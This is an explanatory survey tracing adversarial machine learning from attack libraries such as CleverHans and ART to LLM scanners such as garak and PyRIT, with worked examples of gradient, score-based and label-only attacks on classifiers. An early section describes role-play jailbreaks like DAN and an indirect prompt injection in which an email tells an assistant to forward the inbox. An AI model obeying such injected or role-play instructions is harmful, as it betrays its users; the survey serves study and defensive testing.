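# From adversarial machine learning libraries to LLM vulnerability scanners

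## The tools, the terms and the order in which they appeared

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. Since about 2016, researchers and companies have published free software that carries out such attacks so that others can test their own models. The older programs, called attack libraries, collect published attacks for use in experiments, mainly on models that sort images or text into categories. In the early 2020s, Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, repackaged some of those attacks for security staff. Large language model (LLM) scanners began to appear in 2023. They send many test prompts to an LLM, or to an application built on one, and automatically mark the replies as passes or failures.

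### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. The spam filter in an email account is a familiar case: every message gets the label "spam" or "not spam", and no other answer is possible. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, put this in symbols. For an input x and K possible labels, the classifier computes a probability Fᵢ(x) for each label i, then answers with the most probable label:

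C(x) = arg maxᵢ Fᵢ(x), for i = 1, …, K

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct label is still the same. A spammer makes one by respelling a few words in an advert until it gets past the filter, while readers can still tell that it is an advert. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a short one for a classifier that judges whether a text is favourable. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the rating to negative, with 100% confidence.

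The change itself is the perturbation, written ρ. In the notation of Nicolae and colleagues, the attacker looks for a ρ such that

C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x), while the size of ρ stays small.

This is an untargeted attack, in which any new label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the label in advance. The condition compares the classifier's labels for the two images without using the correct label. It relies instead on the change being small, because if a person can hardly tell the images apart, the same label is presumably correct for both.

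In *AdversariaLib*, Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) show the process on handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier to tell 3s from 7s, then altered the pixels of a 3 step by step until the classifier labelled it a 7. The altered digit looked nothing like a 7.

How an attacker finds a perturbation depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient is the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. For an image, it shows which pixels to lighten or darken and which ones matter most. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be scores, a label or text. A spammer with an ordinary email account has black-box access to the spam filter. He can send himself a message,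 see which folder it lands in, and try again.

### Language models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A large language model generates text in reply to text, with no fixed set of possible outputs. A chatbot built on one may write two different letters when asked twice to draft a complaint to a landlord, and both may be good. When announcing its tool PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) listed this variability as one of the ways testing generative systems differs from testing ordinary software, where repeating an attack would likely give similar results.

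A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to break into a house, but give the explanation as dialogue when the user asks it to play a retired burglar reminiscing about his trade. The widely circulated "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreaks use similar role-play.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's builder or user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their email, and one message might tell it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the sender has taken control of it without opening the application. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside material that the model reads. A MITRE announcement carried by Business Wire lists a real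 case from 2023, an indirect prompt injection weakness in ChatGPT, as "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak".

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" overlap in practice. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) lists the DAN prompts among its options for testing prompt injection, although a DAN prompt tries to bypass the developer's refusals and needs no third party. Two tools that report on "prompt injection" may therefore have tested different things.

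### From CleverHans to Augustus

CleverHans came out in October 2016 as a collaboration between OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University. *cleverhans v0.1* (Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) describes a package with only one attack and one defence. A paper on AdversariaLib, from the University of Cagliari, appeared a month later. Corona and colleagues call their software the first open-source library for evaluating the security of machine learning against targeted attacks. They give no release date, but the newest work they cite is from 2014, so the library may well be older than both the paper and CleverHans.

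The next two libraries were broader. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) presented *Foolbox*, from the University of Tübingen, as an improvement on CleverHans, with more than 15 attacks and connections to six machine learning frameworks. IBM Research followed in 2018 with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which by version 1.0.0 could attack decision trees and other older kinds of classifier as well as neural networks. It also covered poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. TextAttack (Morris et al., 2020), from the University of Virginia and MIT, collected 16 published attacks on language-processing models in one package. Most of those attacks targeted classifiers, but the package also supported models that generate text, such as translations and summaries.

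Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 for security operators (penetration testers, red-team members and security analysts) rather than machine learning researchers. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. On 2 March 2023 MITRE (2023) announced Arsenal, a plug-in it had built with Microsoft for CALDERA, MITRE's platform for automating the behaviour of a simulated intruder.

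Three months after Arsenal, Leon Derczynski released garak. Derczynski's *garak, an llm vulnerability scanner* (2023) documents the first version, which already included DAN attacks and prompt injections disguised by text encoding. Derczynski later joined the chip maker Nvidia, which now supports the tool. Microsoft published PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, on 22 February 2024, and the paper on garak followed that June.

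The two generations overlap. PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote while testing generative systems. Arsenal, a tool built around the older attacks, came out after that work had started.

Promptfoo is harder to date because its purpose changed. D'Angelo, in *Celebrating 100,000 Users*, puts the first open-source release in 2023 and describes a tool for developers who wanted to compare prompts and models systematically. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted its description of itself as software for "evaluating LLM output quality". Adversarial testing came later. Promptfoo's founders set up a company in 2024, and Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved to buy it in March 2026. Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* now describes the company as part of OpenAI and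 the software as still open source.

The most recent tool here is Augustus, from the security company Praetorian. The first version of Praetorian's *Augustus* (2026) dates from 6 February 2026.

In the table, "target" means the model or application under test. The ART entry describes version 1.0.0, and the promptfoo entry describes the current version.

| Tool | Date | Maker | Kind of target | Access needed |
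|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | October 2016 | OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University | Neural-network classifiers, mainly of images | White-box (gradients) |
| AdversariaLib | November 2016 (paper) | University of Cagliari | Classifiers, such as spam filters and digit readers | Knowledge of the classifier, or enough of its labels to train a stand-in |
| Foolbox | 2017 | University of Tübingen | Image classifiers | Gradients, scores or labels, depending on the attack |
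| ART | 2018 | IBM Research | Classifiers of many kinds, mainly of images | White-box or black-box, depending on the attack |
| TextAttack | 2020 | University of Virginia and MIT | Text classifiers; also translation and summarisation models | Mostly black-box |
| Counterfit | 2021 | Microsoft | Models that take text, images or other data | Inputs and outputs of a hosted model |
| Arsenal | March 2023 | MITRE and Microsoft | Networks that contain machine learning systems | None at the start: the plug-in includes steps for finding a model and gaining access to it |
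| garak | June 2023; paper June 2024 | Leon Derczynski, later Nvidia | Anything that returns text for text | Black-box (prompts and replies) |
| promptfoo | 2023; adversarial testing added later | Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo, now OpenAI | Prompts, agents and LLM applications | Black-box (prompts and replies) |
| PyRIT | February 2024 | Microsoft | Generative models and applications | Black-box (prompts and replies) |
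| Augustus | February 2026 | Praetorian | LLMs, through 28 providers | Black-box (prompts and replies) |

### Four senses of descent

One tool can descend from another through shared code, people, design or purpose. Two tools may be closely related in one of these ways and unrelated in the others.

Counterfit is the clearest example of shared code. At its launch, Microsoft described it as an automation layer for frameworks such as ART and TextAttack, so an operator's command in Counterfit can run attack code from those libraries. The Arsenal plug-in adds another layer on top. Its repository lists a step that installs Counterfit among the abilities available in June 2023.

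Counterfit and PyRIT have people in common. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Microsoft author page lists the announcements of both, and he is one of PyRIT's contributors. However, Microsoft did not extend Counterfit. It wrote that the tool "did not meet our needs" for generative applications, because the underlying principles and the ways an attacker could access the system had changed.

Augustus shares garak's design but not its code. Praetorian wrote it in the programming language Go and calls it a reimplementation inspired by garak, which is written in Python. In both tools, a probe produces test prompts aimed at one kind of failure, and a detector checks the reply for that failure. The *Augustus* repository includes tests that compare the Go and Python implementations. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak itself on a tool from outside machine learning, Nmap, which finds the machines and services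 on a network by sending out packets and analysing the responses.

The loosest relation between the tools is a shared purpose. Morris and colleagues wrote that TextAttack "strives to be a solution like cleverhans for the NLP [natural language processing] community". Their design was different, though: TextAttack assembles each attack from interchangeable parts, whereas CleverHans kept its attacks in separate modules. The garak paper makes a similar comparison with ART. It argues that red teams already had libraries like ART for image systems, but for language models they had to rely on researchers publishing their code or write the attacks themselves. This describes a gap that garak could fill, but does not imply that garak runs ART's attacks.

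Promptfoo fits none of the four at its origin. It grew out of ordinary software testing and reached security by another road.

These distinctions matter because some relations between tools are stronger evidence than others that a method carried over. If Counterfit runs an ART attack, the newer tool still uses the old method, whereas two tools that share only a purpose may have entirely different methods. Even shared code shows only that a method reached a new user, and Counterfit's targets were still mostly the kind of model that ART's developers had designed their attacks for.

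The older tools rest on six ideas. Their makers assumed that researchers should share one implementation of each attack, and that the attacker's access determines which attacks are possible. They treated an attack as a small change to a legitimate input and assumed that a program could test whether it succeeded. They summarized the results in a score, such as the attack success rate (the share of attempts the tool counts as successful), and they designed the tools with a particular user in mind.

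Each idea carried over, changed or failed when the targets became models that generate text. An idea carried over if the same definition still serves the same purpose in an LLM scanner. It changed if the purpose remains but needs a new definition, and it failed if the purpose no longer makes sense for a model with no fixed set of answers.

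## Why researchers built shared attack libraries

The first of the six ideas is that researchers should share one implementation of each attack. A published attack is usually a few equations and a description, so two programmers working from the same paper can write programs that behave differently. A reference implementation is a program that researchers agree to treat as the standard version. CleverHans, Foolbox and ART are largely collections of such programs.

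### The comparability argument

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, give the main reason for sharing code. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A researcher tests a model by attacking it and measuring its accuracy on the altered inputs.
2. If accuracy stays high, the model may be robust, meaning that small changes rarely fool it. Alternatively, the researcher may have written a weak version of the attack.
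3. The accuracy figure alone cannot tell a reader which of these is true.
4. When each laboratory writes its own attack, a difference between two models' figures may therefore come from the attack code and not from the models.
5. Results are comparable only if everyone runs the same code.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a case that supports the second step. The makers of one defence had written their own version of projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack that changes an image in many small steps. The usual version changes every pixel by a fixed amount at each step, but theirs changed pixels in proportion to the gradient. When a classifier is very confident, its gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure, so their attack barely changed the image. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard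 measure of the model's error and over 32% with another. Tramèr and colleagues would have expected a gap of a few points. The makers said they had left out the usual step on purpose, but their paper never defined its version of PGD, so a reader would have assumed it was the standard one.

Morris and colleagues found similar differences when they rebuilt published text attacks for TextAttack. One attack had a published success rate of 97.0% against a classifier of film reviews. Their version reached 73.0%, lower as they expected, because it put stricter limits on the wording. For another attack the rate rose from 73.2% to 88.8%, which they attributed to differences in how the target classifiers were trained. Shared attack code removes differences in the wording limits, but classifiers can still be trained differently.

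Testing models with the same attack library makes the results comparable, but Papernot and colleagues go too far when they write that CleverHans assures researchers that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". If everyone runs the same weak attack, a model can score well without being robust.

### Version numbers and reporting rules

Shared code changes over time, so the maintainers of CleverHans also needed a rule for comparing old results with new ones. A version number such as 2.1.0 has three parts, called major, minor and patch. By convention, programmers raise the major number when a change would break other people's programs, and only the patch number for an ordinary bug fix. CleverHans's maintainers decided to raise the major number for a bug fix too if it changed any benchmark result. They told authors to compare only results from versions with the same major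 number.

Suppose a bug in version 2.1.0 made an attack too weak, and a model kept 90% accuracy against it. The corrected attack would appear in version 3.0.0, where the same model might keep only 60%. Readers can tell from the new major version number that accuracy fell because of a change in the attack, not the model.

Foolbox had a similar rule but used the minor number, so its users had to match the first two parts of the version. In *advertorch v0.1*, Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) kept ordinary version numbering for their Borealis AI library and asked authors to report their settings in detail. For PGD, these were the measure of error, the largest change allowed, the number and size of the steps, and whether the attack started from a random point.

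CleverHans also came with a sample sentence for authors to copy, with the version (2.1.0), the attack (the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step), the size of the change (0.3) and the resulting accuracy (97.9%). Authors also had to describe how they prepared their data, since the library did not supply data. These requirements qualify the original argument, because two laboratories can use identical code and still run different tests if one allows larger changes or uses easier images.

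### Foolbox and the smallest successful change

In 2017, Rauber and colleagues wrote that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or worked with only one machine learning framework, and that implementations of the same attack varied too much to compare directly. Their library, Foolbox, addressed both problems with shared code that worked with many frameworks. They also proposed measuring robustness by how large a change to the input an attacker needs to fool the model. A researcher following CleverHans's sample sentence for reporting results would instead fix the size of the change and report the model's remaining accuracy.

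For an input x, let s(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation ρ that makes x + ρ adversarial. The robustness R of a model is the average of these sizes over n test inputs:

s(x) = min d(x, x + ρ), such that x + ρ is adversarial

R = (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

Here d is a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel as a fraction of the range from black to white. A higher R means a more robust model.

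In practice nobody can find the true minimum, because there are far too many possible perturbations to check. An attack finds a small one if it works well, and may find none at all. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change for each input. Here is an invented example with three images and two attacks:

| Image | Change found by attack A | Change found by attack B | Smallest change |
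|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.047 | 0.04 |

The estimate of R is 0.04. A researcher who ran only attack A would have reported 0.06, making the model look 50% more robust. Adding a third attack could lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, so the estimate is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

ART has a measure with a similar name, "empirical robustness", which Nicolae and colleagues define for a single attack. It averages the changes only over the inputs on which that attack succeeded, and divides each change by the size of the input. Suppose attack A had failed on image 3. Leaving out the division, ART's average would cover only images 1 and 2 and come to 0.04 instead of 0.06. The model would look less robust because the attack had failed on the hardest image. Figures from ART and Foolbox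 are therefore not comparable, even for the same attack.

### Defences that passed the standard attacks

Running many attacks helps only if at least one of them suits the model. Between 2018 and 2020, two groups of researchers showed that many published defences had originally been tested only with attacks that did not suit the defended model.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Their developers claimed that the defended models could withstand an attacker with white-box access, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the attacker without a useful gradient but did not eliminate adversarial examples. The team broke six of these seven completely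 and the other partially.

They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after seeing the finished defence, using everything known about how it works. The only limits are those the defence's makers set, such as the largest change allowed to an input.

One of the nine defences, for example, was thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Making the pixel slightly brighter usually leaves the row unchanged, so an ordinary gradient attack has no useful gradient to follow. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the encoding's steps were a smooth slope, and accuracy fell to 0% with the same limit on the size of the change.

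Version 1.0.0 of ART includes thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues had tested. They had reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Including a defence in a library makes it easy to test but is not evidence that it works.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
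- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

The checklist for detecting gradient obfuscation was published with a warning that it might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, and argued that it could not be conclusive.

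By 2020 most researchers proposing defences were trying to test them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got past all 13. Many of the defences' creators had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result does not show that every defence of the period was broken. Accuracy also did not always fall to zero. For one version of a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, it fell from 30% to 11%.

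One of these evaluations used Foolbox. The defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the others to zero, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Its makers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues first ran Foolbox's PGD for 400 steps instead of the makers' 40, and saw the model's error rise and fall erratically. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of each image to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Foolbox supplied working code, but the researchers had to study the defence to know how to use it.

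Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem: for any attack, "it is possible to build a non-robust defense that prevents that attack". The stronger claim for CleverHans fails because once an attack becomes the standard test, someone can, often unintentionally, build a model that passes it but is still easy to fool.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

One response was to make the standard test much harder. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into one package, AutoAttack. Three need white-box access, and the fourth needs only the model's scores. Researchers do not have to choose any settings, which removes a common source of error. An input counts against the model if any of the four attacks succeeds, which matches Foolbox's advice to keep the best result for each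 input.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output does not vary at random. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. They proposed the package as the "minimal test" for any new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

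Tramèr and colleagues accepted that such tests were useful as a first check, but objected to relying on them. AutoAttack had covered four of the 13 defences they examined, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs. They thought no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defence.

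Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the public leaderboard *RobustBench* with AutoAttack as the standard test, and invited other researchers to submit stronger results from adaptive attacks. They excluded three kinds of model on which standard attacks tend to fail: those with zero gradients, those with random behaviour and those that run an optimisation process on each input. These exclusions make the rankings more reliable but limit which models they cover.

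AutoAttack could overestimate the robustness of even a model that met the rules. For a network that used k-winners-take-all, the original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that the black-box attack had done better than the three white-box ones, which is one of the five warning signs. They reran the black-box attack from 30 random starting points, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added an automatic warning to AutoAttack for when the black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks.

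I think this episode shows that a good shared test catches most overstated claims, but passing it doesn't prove that a claim is true.

RobustBench and AutoAttack are both still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, citing its fixed settings and variety of attacks.

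### Using attacks to repair a model

Researchers also meant the libraries to help developers improve their models. The main method is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences and could not disprove the claims made for two of them, both forms of adversarial training.

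Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to make its average error L as small as possible on examples x with correct labels y. The best-known form of adversarial training adds an attacker to the calculation:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max L(x + ρ, y; θ) over all ρ no larger than ε ]

The attacker first looks for the perturbation ρ, up to a size limit ε, that causes the largest error. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and the two steps repeat many times. CleverHans averages the error on original and altered inputs, while ART replaces a share of each training batch, half by default, with altered examples.

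The quality of the attack also matters in adversarial training. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training, using the paper's own attack. Under the stronger attack from Athalye and colleagues, the model's accuracy was only 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because it had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

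Morris and colleagues tested adversarial training on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. They trained it on 3,000 examples to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. In TextAttack, the developer first trains the model normally for a while. The software then attacks every training example, replaces the originals with the altered versions, and periodically generates new ones as the model's weaknesses change.

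The table shows the model's accuracy with no attack and under three attacks. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, and HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement words. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | No attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 2.23% | 23.46% | 64.57% |
| Against TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 29.63% | 40.09% | 55.75% |
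| Against DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 13.42% | 44.74% | 66.87% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%. It also helped against DeepWordBug, an attack not used in training. But accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 77.30% to 61.85%, on a task where guessing would get about half of them right. Accuracy under HotFlip also fell. HotFlip overturned a smaller share of the model's correct answers than before (about 10%, down from 16%), but the model had fewer correct answers to begin with.

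Training against DeepWordBug lowered ordinary accuracy by only about four points, but it gave less protection against TextFooler. These results come from one small model, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. The trade-off also appears in image classifiers. *VanillaBench* reports that the newest robust image classifiers have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, but that a substantial gap remains.

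## What an attacker needs from a classifier: gradients, scores or labels

The second idea built into the older tools is that an attacker's access to the model affects both whether an attack is possible and how much effort it takes. Researchers usually measure this effort in queries, where one query means sending the model one input and reading the answer.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes between access to the whole model, to its scores and to its predicted label alone. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) adds an intermediate case, where the attacker sees only the highest scores. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also describes a "no-box" attacker, who cannot query the model at all. In the table, as before, Fᵢ(x) is the probability of label i and C(x) is the label the classifier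 predicts.

| Access | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Gradients (white-box) | The whole model, including its weights |
| All scores | F₁(x), …, F_K(x) for any input x |
| Top scores | The few highest scores and their labels |
| Label only | C(x) |
| No-box | Nothing |

An attack that needs only labels also works for someone who has the weights, since they can ignore the extra information. But it usually takes far more queries than an attack that uses gradients or scores.

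### Gradients

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures the model's error. The sign function keeps only the direction of each part of the gradient, +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by the same amount, ε.

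The reason for using the sign is that the attacker has a limit on each pixel. For a small change ρ, and a gradient with parts g₁ to gₙ, the loss rises by about

ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + … + ρₙgₙ

If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, since even a pixel with a small gradient adds a little.

Here is an example with only three inputs. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. The weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), so the score is

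0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11

and the label is A. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.15, the new input is (0.25, 0.65, 0.15), and the score is

0.5 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.04

The label is now B. Three changes of 0.15 are not very small, but an image has thousands of inputs, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks behave enough like this simple sum for the attack to work on them. One network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

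Papernot and colleagues print the formula without the sign in their CleverHans report, so that each input changes in proportion to its gradient. With the same ε as in the example above, an attack written from the printed formula would change the three inputs by only 0.075, 0.045 and 0.03. The score would fall to 0.053, and the label would still be A. Rauber and colleagues list the versions with and without the sign as separate attacks in Foolbox.

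FGSM uses the gradient at the original image only. In the three-input classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so one large step is as good as many small ones. In a neural network it changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore recalculates it after every step:

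1. Start from the original image, or from a random point no more than ε away from it.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a pixel's value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53, though other pixels may still be changing.

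According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Madry and colleagues used 7 to 100 steps. They found that attacks from many random starting points reached similar loss, and argued from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Each step needs one gradient, which anyone with the weights can compute in a single backward pass.

### Scores

Without the weights, an attacker cannot calculate the gradient but can estimate it. The method is to raise one input value slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the scores:

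gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is a loss the attacker computes from the scores, h is a small number, and eᵢ means that only input i changes. In the three-input example, with f as the score itself, raising the first input by 0.01 gives 0.115 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.105. Dividing the difference, 0.01, by 0.02 gives 0.5, the first weight. Doing the same for the other two inputs gives their weights, for a total of six queries.

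The difficulty is that each gradient takes two queries for every input value. A 28×28 greyscale image has 784 values, so one gradient takes 1,568 queries. A 256×256 colour image has three values per pixel, or 196,608 values, so one gradient takes 393,216 queries. An attack with 100 steps on the larger image would need over 39 million.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed the ZOO attack to avoid most of this work. It updates a small batch of values at a time, 128 in their experiments. For large images, it starts with a coarse 32×32 pattern of changes, which it enlarges to fit the image, and later concentrates on the areas where the changes have been largest.

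Another solution is to change every pixel at once in a random direction. Ilyas and colleagues did this with a technique called natural evolution strategies, and estimated that it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a close relative, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). SPSA works as follows:

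1. Choose a random direction v by giving every input value either +1 or −1.
2. Query the model twice, once with the whole image moved slightly along v and once with it moved the opposite way.
3. Divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two images' values. This gives the slope along v.
4. Multiply the slope by v to get a rough estimate of the gradient.
5. Average the estimates from many random directions, then take a step and project the image back within the limit, as in PGD.

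The three-input classifier shows why the average works. The table covers every possible direction, leaving out exact opposites, which give the same estimates.

| Direction v | Slope along v | Slope × v |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, +1) | 1.0 | (1.0, −1.0, 1.0) |
| (+1, +1, +1) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (−1, +1, +1) | −0.6 | (0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | | (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) |

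The average equals the three weights exactly. Computing it took eight queries instead of six, so the method saves no queries on an input this small. On a large image, the attacker can stop after trying a tiny fraction of the possible directions, because a rough estimate is enough to make progress.

Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories. The classifier was 75% accurate when not under attack. With batches of 2,048 at each step, SPSA and natural evolution strategies both reduced accuracy to 2%. A version of ZOO without its main shortcuts reduced it only to 43%.

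Their main aim was to test defences that hide the gradient, not to save queries, so they chose large batches to make the attack reliable. One of these defences compressed every image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step with no usable gradient. The classifier kept 15% accuracy against adversarial images made for the undefended model, but SPSA, which needs only the final scores, reduced this to 0%. CleverHans includes SPSA.

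Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when they see less of the classifier's output. They attacked one ImageNet classifier at three levels of access, choosing a random target label for each image and changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
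| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier returns only its top score, the attacker can't see the target label's score unless that label ranks first. The team therefore started with an image from the target category and gradually blended in the original image, keeping the target label on top. When the classifier returned no scores at all, they estimated one by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target label came back, which takes many queries per estimate.

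Ilyas and colleagues report that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 per image if the attacker could see all the scores and about $6,500 if they could see only the label.

The team also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of the team's published examples took about 20,000 queries.

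### Labels alone

If an attacker can see only the label, most small changes to an image reveal nothing, because the answer stays the same. The label changes only at the decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts on the far side of this boundary and works back towards the original image:

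1. Start with any image that gets a wrong label, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, use a picture from the target category.
2. Move a short distance in a random direction, staying equally far from the original image.
3. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, move slightly closer to the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
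5. Adjust the size of the moves. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, make them shorter.
6. Repeat until the image can hardly get any closer to the original.

In one example, the attacker started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat, but the classifier still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

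Running the Boundary Attack until it stops improving takes much longer. For one ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million predictions per image. DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients, and Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were similar in size to those of the gradient attacks, typically larger than DeepFool's but smaller than Carlini and Wagner's.

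The Boundary Attack can also succeed where a gradient attack fails. Brendel and colleagues tested it on defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradient almost vanish. FGSM failed completely, but on handwritten digits the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger changes than it did for an undefended model. This is one reason a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

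They also ran the attack on two Clarifai services, which identified brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack didn't use them. It succeeded, though these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

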